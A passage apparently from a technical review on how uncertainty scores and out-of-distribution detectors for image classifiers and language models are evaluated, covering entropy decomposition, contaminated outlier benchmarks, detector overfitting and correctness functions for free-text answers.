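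Outlier detectors have done poorly in search-based tests. Zhang and colleagues cite 2023 work by Inkawhich and colleagues, which found that deliberate changes to inputs can easily defeat existing detectors. It also found that adding a detector gives an attacker more ways to interfere with a system, because the attacker can target the detector as well as the classifier. A high AUROC on unaltered outliers is therefore no evidence that a detector will withstand an attack.

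Testers can also look for difficult inputs instead of altering existing ones. ImageNet-A consists of 7,500 photographs that its collectors kept because a leading classifier of the time got them wrong. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, only one of the ten methods for predicting accuracy had a rank correlation above 0.7 on these photographs, and ATC had 0.503. Because the photographs were chosen to defeat that classifier, they are not the worst case for a newer one.

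## Experiments on what the scores measure

When a classifier labels a photograph "dog" with a probability of 0.8, a tester can check the label but not whether 0.8 was the right probability. Nor can the tester check how much of the uncertainty came from a blurry picture and how much from too few training examples. The survey *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) listed the empirical evaluation of uncertainty estimates among its open questions. *Position* (2026), which argues that uncertainty estimation for language models is a form of clustering, still treats the lack of ground truth as a central obstacle.

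Testers use the classifier's errors as a stand-in for total uncertainty, outliers for epistemic uncertainty, and disagreement between human annotators for aleatoric uncertainty. A score can do well on a stand-in without measuring the quantity it is named after, as when a detector reacts only to differences in sharpness. Error tests such as FD-Shifts count all errors alike, so they can't distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

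### The entropy decomposition

The usual way to split uncertainty in two is the entropy formula from the first section. For M networks that give class probabilities p₁ to p_M, with average p̄, it is

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + epistemic term

where H(p) = −Σ_c p_c log₂ p_c and the average on the right is the aleatoric term. Here are two ensembles of two networks each, looking at a picture that shows either a cat or a dog:

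| Ensemble | P(cat), network 1 | P(cat), network 2 | Average | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.971 | 0.971 | 0 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.971 | 0.675 | 0.296 |

Both ensembles have the same average prediction, so the softmax baseline gives them the same confidence. According to the formula, more training data would reduce B's uncertainty but not A's, because A's picture is ambiguous.

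The arithmetic is correct, but this interpretation may not be. Suppose the true probability of "cat" for such pictures is 0.90. The true aleatoric uncertainty is then 0.469 bits, but B's formula gives 0.675. If the true probability is 0.30, the true value is 0.881. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) point out in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that the aleatoric term is only the model's current guess at the true value, and is neither an upper nor a lower bound on it. Ensemble A can be wrong too. If the true probability is 0.99 and both networks make the same mistake, the epistemic term is still zero.

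The epistemic term also isn't highest when the model has the least information. It is only 0.28 bits when every probability of "cat" between 0 and 1 is equally plausible, which is a common way to describe complete ignorance. It rises to 1 bit if the only candidates are 0 and 1, equally weighted, even though this rules out every value in between.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) attributes the confusion to researchers using "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for several different quantities. One of these is the entropy that would remain after training on unlimited data. The aleatoric term estimates this entropy, but the estimate can be very inaccurate. The paper recommends starting from the decision that depends on the prediction and the loss from a wrong prediction. The matching measure of uncertainty is variance when the loss is squared error, and entropy when it is log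 loss.

### Testing the split

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested whether the two terms behave differently in practice. They reimplemented 19 uncertainty estimators and evaluated them on 13 tasks with ImageNet and CIFAR-10. On ImageNet they left out one method because it was unstable, and they trained the other 18 from the same pretrained network. Twelve of the estimators give several predictions per input or a distribution over predictions, so the entropy formula applies to them.

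For each of these twelve estimators, the team ranked the test images by the aleatoric term and by the epistemic term. An ambiguous picture of familiar objects should rank high on the first and low on the second. But the two rankings were strongly correlated, with a rank correlation between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve estimators on ImageNet and at least 0.93 for eleven of them on CIFAR-10. A second decomposition formula did not separate the two terms any better.

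Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are relatively rare in ImageNet's training data, so a model learns less about them. The team estimated this unavoidable correlation at no more than 0.45. Two scores, the Mahalanobis distance and the uncertainty of an ordinary classifier, had a correlation of only 0.15, so separate scores are possible on this data.

The other tasks tested each estimator against a stand-in, using whichever way of turning its predictions into a single number worked best:

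| Task | Stand-in | Result on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic uncertainty | Corrupted against clean images | Mahalanobis distance best; DDU worst, with an AUROC of 0.675 |
| Aleatoric uncertainty | Disagreement between annotators | Rank correlation of 0.37 to 0.46 for almost all; Mahalanobis distance near zero |
| Detecting errors | The classifier's own errors | Evidential networks best; most others within 0.014 of an ordinary classifier's AUROC |
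| Rejecting uncertain inputs | Accuracy on accepted inputs | Few better than an ordinary classifier; evidential networks lose their lead |
| Calibration | Frequency of correct answers | Laplace approximation and temperature scaling much better than an ordinary classifier |

Evidential networks learn to output a distribution over class probabilities. They were better at detecting errors but also made more of them, so they were no longer ahead when the score included accuracy. The Laplace approximation puts a Gaussian distribution around the trained weights of the last layer.

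The first row shows how little a test can prove when it uses a stand-in for epistemic uncertainty. The Mahalanobis method won after tuning on the same level of corruption that the test used, and its advantage disappeared one level higher. DDU also models the features of the training data but came last, so the idea behind a score did not reliably predict its result. Corruption is also an imperfect stand-in because heavy blur destroys information that no amount of training data could restore, so part of the uncertainty it adds is aleatoric.

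Results on one data set were poor predictors of results on the other. For nine of the thirteen tasks, the rankings of estimators on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet had a correlation of 0.5 or less. On ImageNet, most estimators detected errors almost as well even when corruption cut accuracy below 25%, but on CIFAR-10 they got worse at it as accuracy fell.

De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024) argue in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* that a high correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic terms is weaker evidence of failure than it seems. If the true uncertainties rise and fall together across a data set, accurate estimates must also be correlated. They therefore changed one source of uncertainty at a time. In one experiment they trained on between 1% and 100% of the data, which should change only the epistemic term. In the other they randomly swapped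 between 0% and 100% of the training labels, which should mainly change the aleatoric term.

Each uncertainty term must change when its own source of uncertainty changes and stay the same when the other source changes. Testers need to check the second condition too, because total uncertainty responds to both sources and would pass as a measure of either kind if they checked only the first.

With an ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet, the epistemic term met both conditions. It closely tracked the accuracy lost with smaller training sets, and its correlation with the effect of label noise was only 0.015. The aleatoric term responded to label noise as it should, but it also changed with the amount of training data, with an absolute correlation of 0.947. When the team fine-tuned an ensemble from pretrained weights for CIFAR-10, both terms responded to the wrong source, with correlations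 above 0.9. *Not Just How Much, But Where* also found worse separation with pretrained networks in its label-noise test. Mucsányi and colleagues used a pretrained network on ImageNet, which may explain part of the correlation they found.

These experiments measure averages over a whole test set, but a system has to handle one input at a time. An epistemic term that is right on average could still fail to distinguish a camera image of an unfamiliar object, which a person may be able to name, from one where the view is blocked, which calls for a new picture. The test also uses changes in accuracy as a proxy for the true uncertainty.

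### The question that outlier detectors answer

Outlier detectors have a similar problem. Li and colleagues argue that most of them don't test whether an input comes from a different distribution. Scores based on class probabilities measure whether the classifier gives similar probabilities to several of its labels, and scores based on features measure whether its internal activations are unusual. Either score can be normal for an outlier, because a classifier only has to learn features that separate its own classes.

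In one experiment, a classifier was trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, and dogs were used as outliers. The classifier was right on 95% of images from the known classes, but its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, because telling cats from airplanes and trucks does not require any feature that distinguishes cats from dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

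The same problem appeared in larger networks. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on labeled features of both inliers and outliers, taken from four networks trained on ImageNet. They call this classifier an oracle because a real detector isn't trained on labeled examples of the outliers it will encounter. Even the oracle couldn't fully separate the more difficult outliers from ImageNet images. With features from a much larger network pretrained on internet-scale data, the oracle's AUROC on those outliers was still below 0.95.

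The experiment shows that the features overlap considerably, but the paper goes too far in describing this remaining error as irreducible for any method that uses them. A linear classifier can only draw a flat boundary, so a curved one might separate the same features better. A detector could also use earlier layers of the network.

Much of the remaining gap came from features that were irrelevant to the particular outliers. Keeping only the directions in feature space that worked best for a given outlier set raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 0.10 on average. But the directions that helped with one set made detection worse on others, so an engineer can't choose the right ones without knowing the outliers in advance.

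Probability-based scores failed in other ways. They separated photographs of striped textures from ImageNet images no better than chance. In a language test, the base model was trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The threshold that accepted 95% of inliers also accepted more than 95% of the sentence pairs from SNLI, a different dataset. However, SNLI uses the same three labels, so the model may well have classified many of these pairs correctly.

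Better estimates of epistemic uncertainty would not solve the problem either. A model trained on unlimited pictures of cats and dogs would have no uncertainty about its weights, but it could still encounter an airplane. Li and colleagues trained a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks whose last layer represented uncertainty about its weights. As the training set grew, this uncertainty shrank and outlier detection got worse.

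Density models come closer to the right question but still miss it. Li and colleagues illustrate this with single numbers instead of images. The inliers follow a normal distribution with mean 0, the outliers one with mean 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A perfect density model of the inliers flags numbers far from zero in either direction, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. The best possible score is the ratio of the two densities:

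outlier density / inlier density = exp(2x − 2)

This ratio rises with x, so it flags only large numbers and reaches an AUROC of 0.92. A value of −3 is rare among inliers but even rarer among outliers, so flagging it as an outlier is a mistake. A density model that wrongly put the inliers' mean far below zero would rank the numbers in the same order as the ratio, so it would detect outliers better than the correct model.

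If the outliers had a mean of −2 instead, the best score would flag only low numbers. No single score can be best for every kind of outlier, so the choice of outliers in a benchmark determines which score is best on it.

Some failures have simpler causes. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) examined a benchmark whose outliers included a class from the model's training data. Correcting this mistake raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911.

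### Judging an alarm by the errors it catches

The strongest reply to Li and colleagues is that a detector can be useful without identifying which distribution an input came from. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) agree with Jaeger and colleagues that a detector should stop wrong predictions, and that outliers are only a proxy for these. By this standard, a high score for an ambiguous ImageNet photograph is not a mistake if the classifier gets it wrong. The detector should also accept any SNLI pair that the base model classifies correctly.

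To test how well outlier detection stands in for error detection, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect outlier detector on combinations of 27 outlier sets and two networks. When the outliers were new classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most cases, and the errors it missed were all on inliers. When the outliers were altered images of known classes, it missed more errors and also rejected many correct predictions.

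They then compared six real detectors on the same data, once by the outliers each caught and once by the errors. Different detectors did best in the two comparisons. Outside-the-Box caught clearly the largest share of errors, but it did not stand out at catching outliers.

This reply answers the criticism for familiar inputs with uncertain labels and for shifted inputs that the classifier gets right, but not for the dogs in the cat experiment. Any label the classifier gives a dog is wrong, and an alarm that uses the same features is unlikely to catch the mistake, whether the tester counts the dog as an outlier or as an error.

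### Regret as a test of epistemic uncertainty

An error alarm also does not need to identify the source of the uncertainty. For scores that claim to do so, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, propose a more direct test. They split the expected loss of each prediction into two parts:

expected loss = expected loss of the best possible prediction + regret

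The best possible prediction uses the true class probabilities, so its loss comes only from the ambiguity of the input. Regret is the model's additional loss from not having those probabilities. Suppose the true probability of "cat" is 0.90 and the classifier gives 0.55. Under the log loss, the expected loss is 0.62, of which 0.33 is unavoidable and 0.29 is regret. If the loss depends only on the chosen label, the regret is zero, since "cat" is the best choice under both the true probabilities and the classifier's.

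Regret is a natural target for many epistemic scores. A Bayesian model averages over possible weights in proportion to their probability given the training data, and the epistemic term of the entropy formula equals the model's expected log-loss regret under those probabilities. Comparing this term with the actual regret therefore tests how accurately it estimates regret.

The best score depends on the task, even when every probability is known. For outlier detection it is the density ratio, and for avoiding errors it is the total expected loss. For active learning, which chooses the inputs to label next, it is how much a new label would improve the retrained model.

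Since regret depends on the true class probabilities, the team used data sets with many human labels per image and treated the share of annotators who chose each class as its probability. CIFAR-10H, for example, has about fifty labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. APPA-REAL has several guesses of each pictured person's age. The team ranked 14 methods by how well their epistemic scores picked out the inputs with the most regret, and compared this ranking with those from other tasks:

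| Task | Rank correlation with the regret test, CIFAR-10H | APPA-REAL |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting near outliers | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| Detecting far outliers | 0.04 | 0.47 |
| Active learning | 0.18 | −0.08 |
| Rejecting predictions with high expected loss | 0.96 | 0.92 |

Randomness in training does not explain the low values, because the regret rankings from two training runs had correlations of 0.93 and 0.92. But there were only 14 methods, and if they were a random sample, a correlation of 0.18 would be compatible with true correlations from about −0.4 to 0.65.

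The results support the claim that outlier detection is a poor test of regret. They give less reason to replace the ordinary rejection test, which ranked the methods almost identically to the regret test. On CIFAR-10H, the images with the highest expected loss also had the highest regret, so the two tests were bound to produce similar rankings. On one set of tree photographs, however, the correlation between the rankings was only 0.25 after the team trained networks on the full distributions of annotators' labels.

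The regret ranking also depends on the loss. On CIFAR-10H, rankings under the log loss, the Brier score and the error rate had correlations of only 0.25 to 0.44 with one another. The Brier score and error rate rankings correlated about as strongly with the rankings from the outlier tests, at 0.22 to 0.53. The regret test can therefore show only which method is best for a given loss, not which is best at measuring epistemic uncertainty in general. This fits the advice in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* to start from the decision.

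The annotators' labels only approximate the true label probabilities. If 90% of all possible annotators would call a picture a cat, the share in a sample of fifty is typically off by about four percentage points. Annotators can also make the same mistake on a small, unclear image. Regret is broader than the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty because it includes errors caused by the network's design or by imperfect training, which more data might not remove.

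Paplhám and colleagues also provide evidence on the dispute about correlated terms. On CIFAR-10H, the aleatoric and epistemic parts calculated from the annotators' labels had a correlation of 0.87, which supports de Jong and colleagues' objection that good estimates can be strongly correlated. On the two data sets where expected loss and regret differed clearly, separate estimates could have helped a system trade one against the other. But the best combination of a method's two estimates came only 4% and 9% closer to the ideal than the better of the two alone. Mucsányi and colleagues were therefore probably right that current methods separate the two kinds of uncertainty badly, although the correlation they measured was weak evidence of this.

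## Re-examinations of the benchmarks

Outlier tests rely on the assumption that no outlier belongs to a known class. That assumption was false in the object-detection benchmark whose outliers included people. Researchers who rechecked the standard benchmarks for image classifiers found similar faults, and some published improvements disappeared when they corrected the faults.

### Known objects among the outliers

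Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of eleven outlier sets for ImageNet-1K. They counted an image as contaminated if it showed an object from any of the thousand ImageNet classes, even in the background, and they ignored unclear cases. Five of the sets show how common the problem was:

| Outlier set | Contaminated images | Example of an outlier label and the known class in the picture |
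|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | hayfield, hay |
| Species | 57.0% | fungi, mushroom |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | rainbow lorikeet, lorikeet |
| Textures | 25.6% | striped, zebra |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | analytical balance, scale |

The two cleanest sets were OpenImage-O, at 4.9%, and a set of plant photographs from iNaturalist, at 2.5%.

Bitterwolf and colleagues measure the *miss rate*, the share of outliers that a detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of inliers. If a share c of the outlier set is contaminated, then

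reported miss rate = c · (share of contaminated images accepted) + (1 − c) · true miss rate

A perfect detector that accepts 95% of the known objects in Places would have a reported miss rate of about 57%. Contamination also lowers AUROC. On SSB-hard, a detector that separates every real outlier from the inliers, but scores the contaminated images like ordinary inliers, has an AUROC of 0.584 + 0.416 · 0.5, or about 0.79. A detector can exceed this only by giving known objects higher outlier scores than ordinary ImageNet images. SSB-hard is one of the two near sets for ImageNet in OpenOOD, the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, so the near AUROCs published there are also affected, but less.

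Contamination can also hide differences between detectors. With ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, the softmax baseline missed 69.4% of the Places sample and the Mahalanobis distance missed 66.2%. After Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images, the rates fell to 55.6% and 43.8%, and the gap widened from about three percentage points to about twelve. The later rates are imprecise because only about 150 images remained.

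The test penalizes better classifiers the most, because they recognize more of the known objects in the outlier images. In one picture of a flying fox, a vision transformer confidently recognized the oranges in the background, which the test counted as a missed outlier. A weaker ResNet-50 misclassified the picture as a squirrel monkey, but with low confidence, so the test counted it as a success.

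This example also shows that the audit depends on a debatable definition of an outlier. The answer "orange" doesn't help someone who wants to know which animal is in the picture, and that person could reasonably call the picture an outlier. This doubt doesn't arise when the classes themselves overlap, as with rainbow lorikeets and lorikeets.

To avoid both problems, Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO, the other near set in OpenOOD, and checked every image themselves. They concluded that a clean and difficult outlier set needs such checks, because automatic filtering would require a detector that already solves outlier detection.

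### Differences that have nothing to do with class

Even a clean outlier set may differ from the inliers in more than its classes. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, therefore took outliers from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that ImageNet-1K's classes come from. They removed related and visually ambiguous classes by hand, which left 31,807 images in 637 classes. They then tested nine scores on 13 convolutional networks. The table gives average AUROCs for four of the scores:

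| Score | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD | Failure AUROC with ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 0.846 | 0.798 | 0.869 |
| Highest logit | 0.879 | 0.805 | 0.841 |
| ViM | 0.889 | 0.798 | 0.825 |
| ASH | 0.901 | 0.795 | 0.810 |

ViM combines the logits with a measure of how unusual the features are. The three newer scores beat the softmax baseline by 0.033 to 0.055 on OpenImage-O, whose images come from another collection, but none beats it by more than 0.007 on ImageNet-OOD. In the last column, the classifier's errors on ImageNet images count as positives along with the outliers, and the baseline is clearly best.

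The new outliers are also harder to detect, which could explain part of the lost advantage. Yang and colleagues therefore compared pictures of new classes with restyled pictures of known classes, such as drawings. Both sets were about equally similar to ImageNet photographs. ViM and two other newer scores were more sensitive to the change of style than to the new classes.

They also found that the highest logit's small advantage came from giving lower outlier scores to ImageNet images that the classifier had misclassified. It ranked the outliers almost exactly as the softmax baseline did. The lower scores raise AUROC, but in use they would produce more silent failures.

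A network with random weights has not learned any distribution, so no detector should separate inliers from outliers with it. On five such networks, however, the detectors gave blurred ImageNet images higher outlier scores than ordinary images, and gave noisy images lower scores. On ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC stayed near 0.5. Blur alone can therefore produce a good AUROC, though the experiment does not prove that detectors use the same cues with a trained network.

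Bitterwolf and colleagues check for the opposite fault, missing obvious outliers. They made 17 kinds of synthetic image, such as plain black ones, and count a detector as failing on a kind if it misses more than 10% of those images. With ConvNeXt, the Mahalanobis distance missed every black, white and grey image, while a score based on the angle between an image's features and the class means missed none. Such failures matter for a detector used with a camera, since a covered lens also produces a black image.

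### Detectors that learn to recognize a data set

Some detectors use outliers during development, to choose a constant or to fit a combination of several scores. Researchers usually check the fit on new images from the same outlier set. This rules out the possibility that the detector has only memorized individual images. But if the outlier set consists of photographs of textures, a detector that has only learned to recognize such photographs would still pass.

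*Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* measures the effect by fitting each detector in two ways. In the usual protocol, the detector is fitted on half of an outlier set and scored on the other half. In the hold-out protocol, it is fitted on the other outlier sets and scored on the same images. The inliers are the same both times, so any difference in results comes from fitting the detector on the target set. The paper uses 11 ImageNet networks with five outlier sets, and six CIFAR-100 networks with six outlier sets.

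The comparison also needs a score that uses no outliers at all. The paper takes the Mahalanobis distances d_c from an image to every class mean and computes

log(smallest d_c) − log(variance of the d_c over all classes)

These are the average miss rates:

| Fitted part | ImageNet, usual | ImageNet, held out | CIFAR-100, usual | CIFAR-100, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.70% | 41.70% | 72.72% | 72.72% |
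| Linear combination of 13 scores | 32.95% | 38.80% | 63.87% | 74.63% |
| Neural network on the same 13 scores | 29.27% | 39.06% | 55.97% | 75.51% |
| Linear combination of all features | 4.98% | 35.32% | 26.20% | 79.84% |

On ImageNet, the last detector misses only 4.98% of outliers under the usual protocol, but 35.32% when they come from a source not used to fit it. That is still better than fitting nothing, so part of what it learned was useful. On CIFAR-100, all three fitted detectors do worse on held-out sources than the score that uses no outliers.

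The AUROC gap between the protocols depended on whether the detector's input shows which class an image resembles. Suppose the outliers used for fitting are mostly flowers, and their features lie close to the class "daisy". A detector that receives the distance to each named class can learn that images near "daisy" are outliers, which is useless for detecting unknown animals. Ordinary overfitting doesn't explain the gap. With the 13 scores as input, increasing the number of fitted parameters from 13 to about 540,000 widened it by only 0.016.

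To test this explanation, the paper fitted detectors on the full list of class distances and on the same list sorted by size. Sorting keeps the distances but removes the information about which class each belongs to. The AUROC gap fell from 0.083 to 0.031 on ImageNet and from 0.168 to 0.068 on CIFAR-100. The gap fell for all 17 networks.

For a linear detector, a formula predicts the gap. Let L be the distance in feature space between the average inlier and the average outlier of the target set, measured in standard deviations. Let θ be the angle between the direction of that set and the combined direction of the other sets. Then

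loss of separation = L · (1 − cos θ)

If L is 2 and θ is 60°, the separation falls from 2 standard deviations to 1, and AUROC falls from 0.92 to 0.76. If all outlier sets lay in the same direction, θ would be zero and neither would fall. The prediction had a rank correlation of 0.973 with the measured gap across 274 combinations of network and input. The formula assumes that inliers and outliers have the same covariance, so it is only an analogy for neural-network detectors.

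Training the detector on more outlier sources narrows the gap. With the unsorted distances on ImageNet, the gap fell from 0.137 with one other set to 0.083 with four. It was still shrinking at four sets, so a more varied collection might reduce it further.

Many papers choose a single constant on a set that OpenOOD reserves for tuning. This changed the average AUROC by less than 0.001 compared with choosing it on the other sets. However, the tuning images come from a collection that is also in the test, so the result supports tuning one constant this way but not fitting anything larger.

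An earlier paper, *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024), tested Outlier Exposure, which trains the classifier itself on outliers. With the highest logit as the score, this training raised the average AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.944 to 0.986. On new classes for ImageNet and three more specialized data sets, the average fell from 0.841 to 0.808 with scenery as training outliers and to 0.711 with photographs from the web. The training outliers produced activations similar to those of the test outliers in the CIFAR-10 experiments. The resemblance was weaker in the larger experiments. This is only a correlation, but it fits the results of the hold-out protocol.

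### Rankings that change with the data

Detectors built on vision-language models such as CLIP often need no fitting, because they compare an image with a list of class names. Users can therefore move them to a new task by changing the names, and may assume that the best detector on ImageNet is still the best there. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, tested this assumption with seven detectors on 17 inlier sets. The miss rates of four of them with CLIP vary greatly:

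| Inliers | MCM | Highest similarity | Mahalanobis distance | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 61% | 75% | 96% | 47% |
| CIFAR-100 | 83% | 65% | 39% | 89% |
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 32% | 24% | 0% | 70% |
| CUB-200, bird species | 23% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| EuroSAT, satellite images | 98% | 61% | 0% | 38% |

NegLabel is the best of the four detectors on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-100 and MNIST. The Mahalanobis distance is the worst on ImageNet and the best, or tied for best, on the other four datasets.

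De la Jara and colleagues explain the changes by the evidence that each detector uses. If s_c is the similarity between an image and class name c, they define

level = highest s_c

sharpness = highest s_c − average s_c

Suppose one image has similarities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 to three class names, and another has 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05. The first has a higher level, but both have a sharpness of 0.10. MCM applies a softmax to the similarities and uses the highest probability as its score. Adding the same amount to every similarity doesn't change the softmax output, so MCM gives both images the same score. A detector that uses the highest similarity instead would score them 0.30 and 0.25.

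Sharpness works well on ImageNet, where an inlier photograph usually matches one of the thousand class names much better than the rest. It fails on EuroSAT because CLIP does not clearly match even inlier satellite images to any class name. On CUB-200, the overall level of similarity, which MCM discards, separates birds from other images almost perfectly.

NegLabel relies on a third kind of evidence, extra labels for unknown things, which it selects from WordNet, a database of English concepts. When De la Jara and colleagues changed the inlier set, the selected labels still overlapped by about 90% with those for ImageNet. These labels helped to recognize images foreign to ImageNet but were of little use for recognizing those foreign to a collection of digits.

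All seven detectors missed more than 80% of outliers on at least one inlier set. Some of these misses may be correct acceptances, as in the contaminated ImageNet sets, because most of the inlier sets shared one pool of outliers and the researchers did not remove classes that also occurred among the inliers. On the ImageNet, CIFAR and MNIST tests, which have their own outlier sets, five of the seven detectors still missed more than 80% of outliers at least once. The ranking of MCM and the highest similarity also reversed between ImageNet and CIFAR-100, so the shared pool cannot fully explain the results.

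Changing the model had a similar effect. De la Jara and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other vision-language models on 13 inlier sets, counting six styles of drawing and photograph as one set. The best of five detectors depended on the model for seven of the 13. They also built a combined detector that flags an input if the original score, the level or the sharpness is unusually low. With CLIP and MCM, it cut the average miss rate on the five standard benchmarks from 42.6% to 30.5%. The average also improved with the other two models, but five of the ten individual results got worse.

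The same study looked for overlap between ImageNet and four older outlier collections. It found one photograph of an igloo in both Places and the ImageNet validation set, with only the file compression differing. It then used CLIP to measure how similar each image was to its closest match among 25,000 ImageNet photographs. At a similarity cut-off that 95% of other ImageNet photographs passed, between 93.7% and 99.3% of the supposed far outliers also passed. These results show that "far" outliers can look much like inliers, but they don't estimate how many images are duplicates.

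De la Jara and colleagues switched to OpenOOD partly to avoid such flaws. But OpenOOD contains SSB-hard and Textures, where Bitterwolf and colleagues had found many known objects.

### Classes that a pretrained model has already seen

A class is new to a classifier trained only on CIFAR-10 if it was absent from the training images. CLIP, however, was trained on data from the web, which probably included most of the everyday objects that testers use as outliers. The survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) describes this as information leakage and recommends more specialized test images, such as tissue samples or satellite photographs. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for vision-language models, argues that class no longer clearly defines the boundary between inliers and outliers. Collecting rare categories does not solve the problem, because they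 may also have been in the pretraining data.

This criticism applies less when "outlier" means an input whose class is not on the system's list of allowed answers, because that definition stays clear even if the model has seen the class before. A fire detector that recognizes steam because CLIP learned about steam is doing what its owner wants. The problem arises when a tester takes success on familiar classes as evidence that the detector will also flag something absent from the pretraining data.

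Bitterwolf and colleagues could test the effect of exposure for models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, because its classes are known. They divided the NINCO classes by whether they overlap with ImageNet-21K and compared networks with and without this pretraining. These are the miss rates with the Mahalanobis distance:

| Network | Overlapping classes: without → with pretraining | Other classes: without → with pretraining |
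|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 60.6% → 26.8% | 56.6% → 31.7% |
| ConvNeXt | 66.8% → 52.6% | 59.3% → 31.0% |

Pretraining seems to improve the model's features generally, as well as showing it some of the test classes. If it helped only by showing the model those classes, only the overlapping classes should improve. The transformer did gain more on the overlapping classes, but ConvNeXt gained more on the others. The evidence is limited because one group has nine classes and the other 55, and the groups differ in difficulty.

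A detector can also miss a class that was in its model's pretraining data. The pretrained transformer missed 98% of Galápagos fur seals, often classifying them as sea lions, which are an ImageNet-1K class. A similar network trained to classify all of ImageNet-21K classified 92% of the same pictures as fur seals. The pretraining data therefore had the information needed to recognize them, but the thousand-class model's detector did not use it.

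Testers cannot divide the classes this way when the pretraining data are secret or too large to search. They can still report results on everyday objects separately from results on material unlikely to be on the web, such as a hospital's unpublished scans.

### Which conclusions hold up

These studies suggest several checks that take much less work than developing a detector. Inspecting 400 randomly chosen outliers by hand is enough to estimate the contaminated share to within about five percentage points. For a detector that learns from outliers, the tester can hold out each source of outliers in turn and include a score trained without outliers for comparison. Trying black images and an untrained network takes only minutes.

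Feature-based scores keep their advantage on uncontaminated data, but only for some networks. On NINCO, the Mahalanobis distance lowered the miss rate of the pretrained transformer by about 24 percentage points compared with the softmax baseline. With a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet-1K, it was no better than the baseline. This difference between networks explains much of the apparent conflict with Yang and colleagues, who tested only convolutional networks and found almost no improvement from newer scores. Bitterwolf and colleagues reached similar overall conclusions on cleaned samples of the eleven older sets, so their result does not depend on NINCO alone.

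Near outliers also remain hard to detect without contamination, although contamination exaggerates the difficulty on SSB-hard. NINCO contains no objects from the classifier's training classes, and the best detector on it still missed 84% of donuts, which the classifier tended to label as bagels.

The large improvements from fitting a detector to outliers mostly disappear when the outliers come from a different source, and so does Outlier Exposure's near-perfect record on small benchmarks. Tests on many more kinds of image now support Zhang and colleagues' observation that no detector is best on every data set. De la Jara and colleagues therefore advise engineers to report the worst result across domains as well as the average, and to test again whenever the inliers or the model change. Each new test needs its own outliers, and someone has to check them for known classes.

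## Experiments on language models, where correctness must be judged

To find an image classifier's errors, a tester compares each predicted class with the true one. A language model answers in free text, where many wordings can be right. If the reference answer is "Paris", then "It is Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are also correct, but neither matches it exactly. Testers therefore need a *correctness function*, which labels each answer right or wrong, before they can grade an uncertainty score. This function can be a formula, another language model or a person.

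The simplest formulas count shared words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that the answer and the reference have in the same order. If P is the share of the answer's words in that series and R is the share of the reference's words, then

ROUGE-L = 2PR / (P + R)

"It is Paris" contains the whole reference, so R is 1. One of its three words matches, so P is 1/3 and ROUGE-L is 0.5. "The capital of France is Paris" scores 0.29. *Position* notes that influential early work accepted an answer if its ROUGE-L was above 0.3. Under that rule, the longer answer would be marked wrong even though it is correct, and "Not Paris", which scores 0.67, would be marked correct.

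A language model acting as judge avoids most such mistakes, but its verdict can change with the prompt, the choice of model or a second run. Human labels are more reliable but expensive. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation. Of these, 61 used an automated function to label the answers, and only 14 of those checked it against human labels.

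### The scores under test

The scores that require the least computation use the probabilities of the tokens (words or parts of words) that the model generated. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so it falls with length. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a ten-token answer has a probability of 0.60 and a hundred-token answer has a probability of 0.006. Length normalization replaces the product with the geometric mean, which is 0.95 for both answers.

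Other scores compare several randomly sampled answers to the same question. *Self-consistency* is the probability that another answer agrees with the first. *Semantic entropy* groups the answers by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. Suppose a model answers "Paris" five times, "It is Paris" three times and "Lyon" twice. Treating each wording as a separate answer gives an entropy of 1.49 bits. Grouping by meaning combines the two Paris wordings into one group of eight, which lowers the entropy to 0.72 bits.

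A model can also rate its own answer. The tester either asks it to state its confidence as a number, or asks it whether the answer is true and takes the probability it assigns to the token "True", a score known as P(True).

*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 methods on trivia, school mathematics and programming. Two scores based on the similarity between sampled answers did best overall. The results depended on the task and on whether the model wrote out its reasoning before answering.

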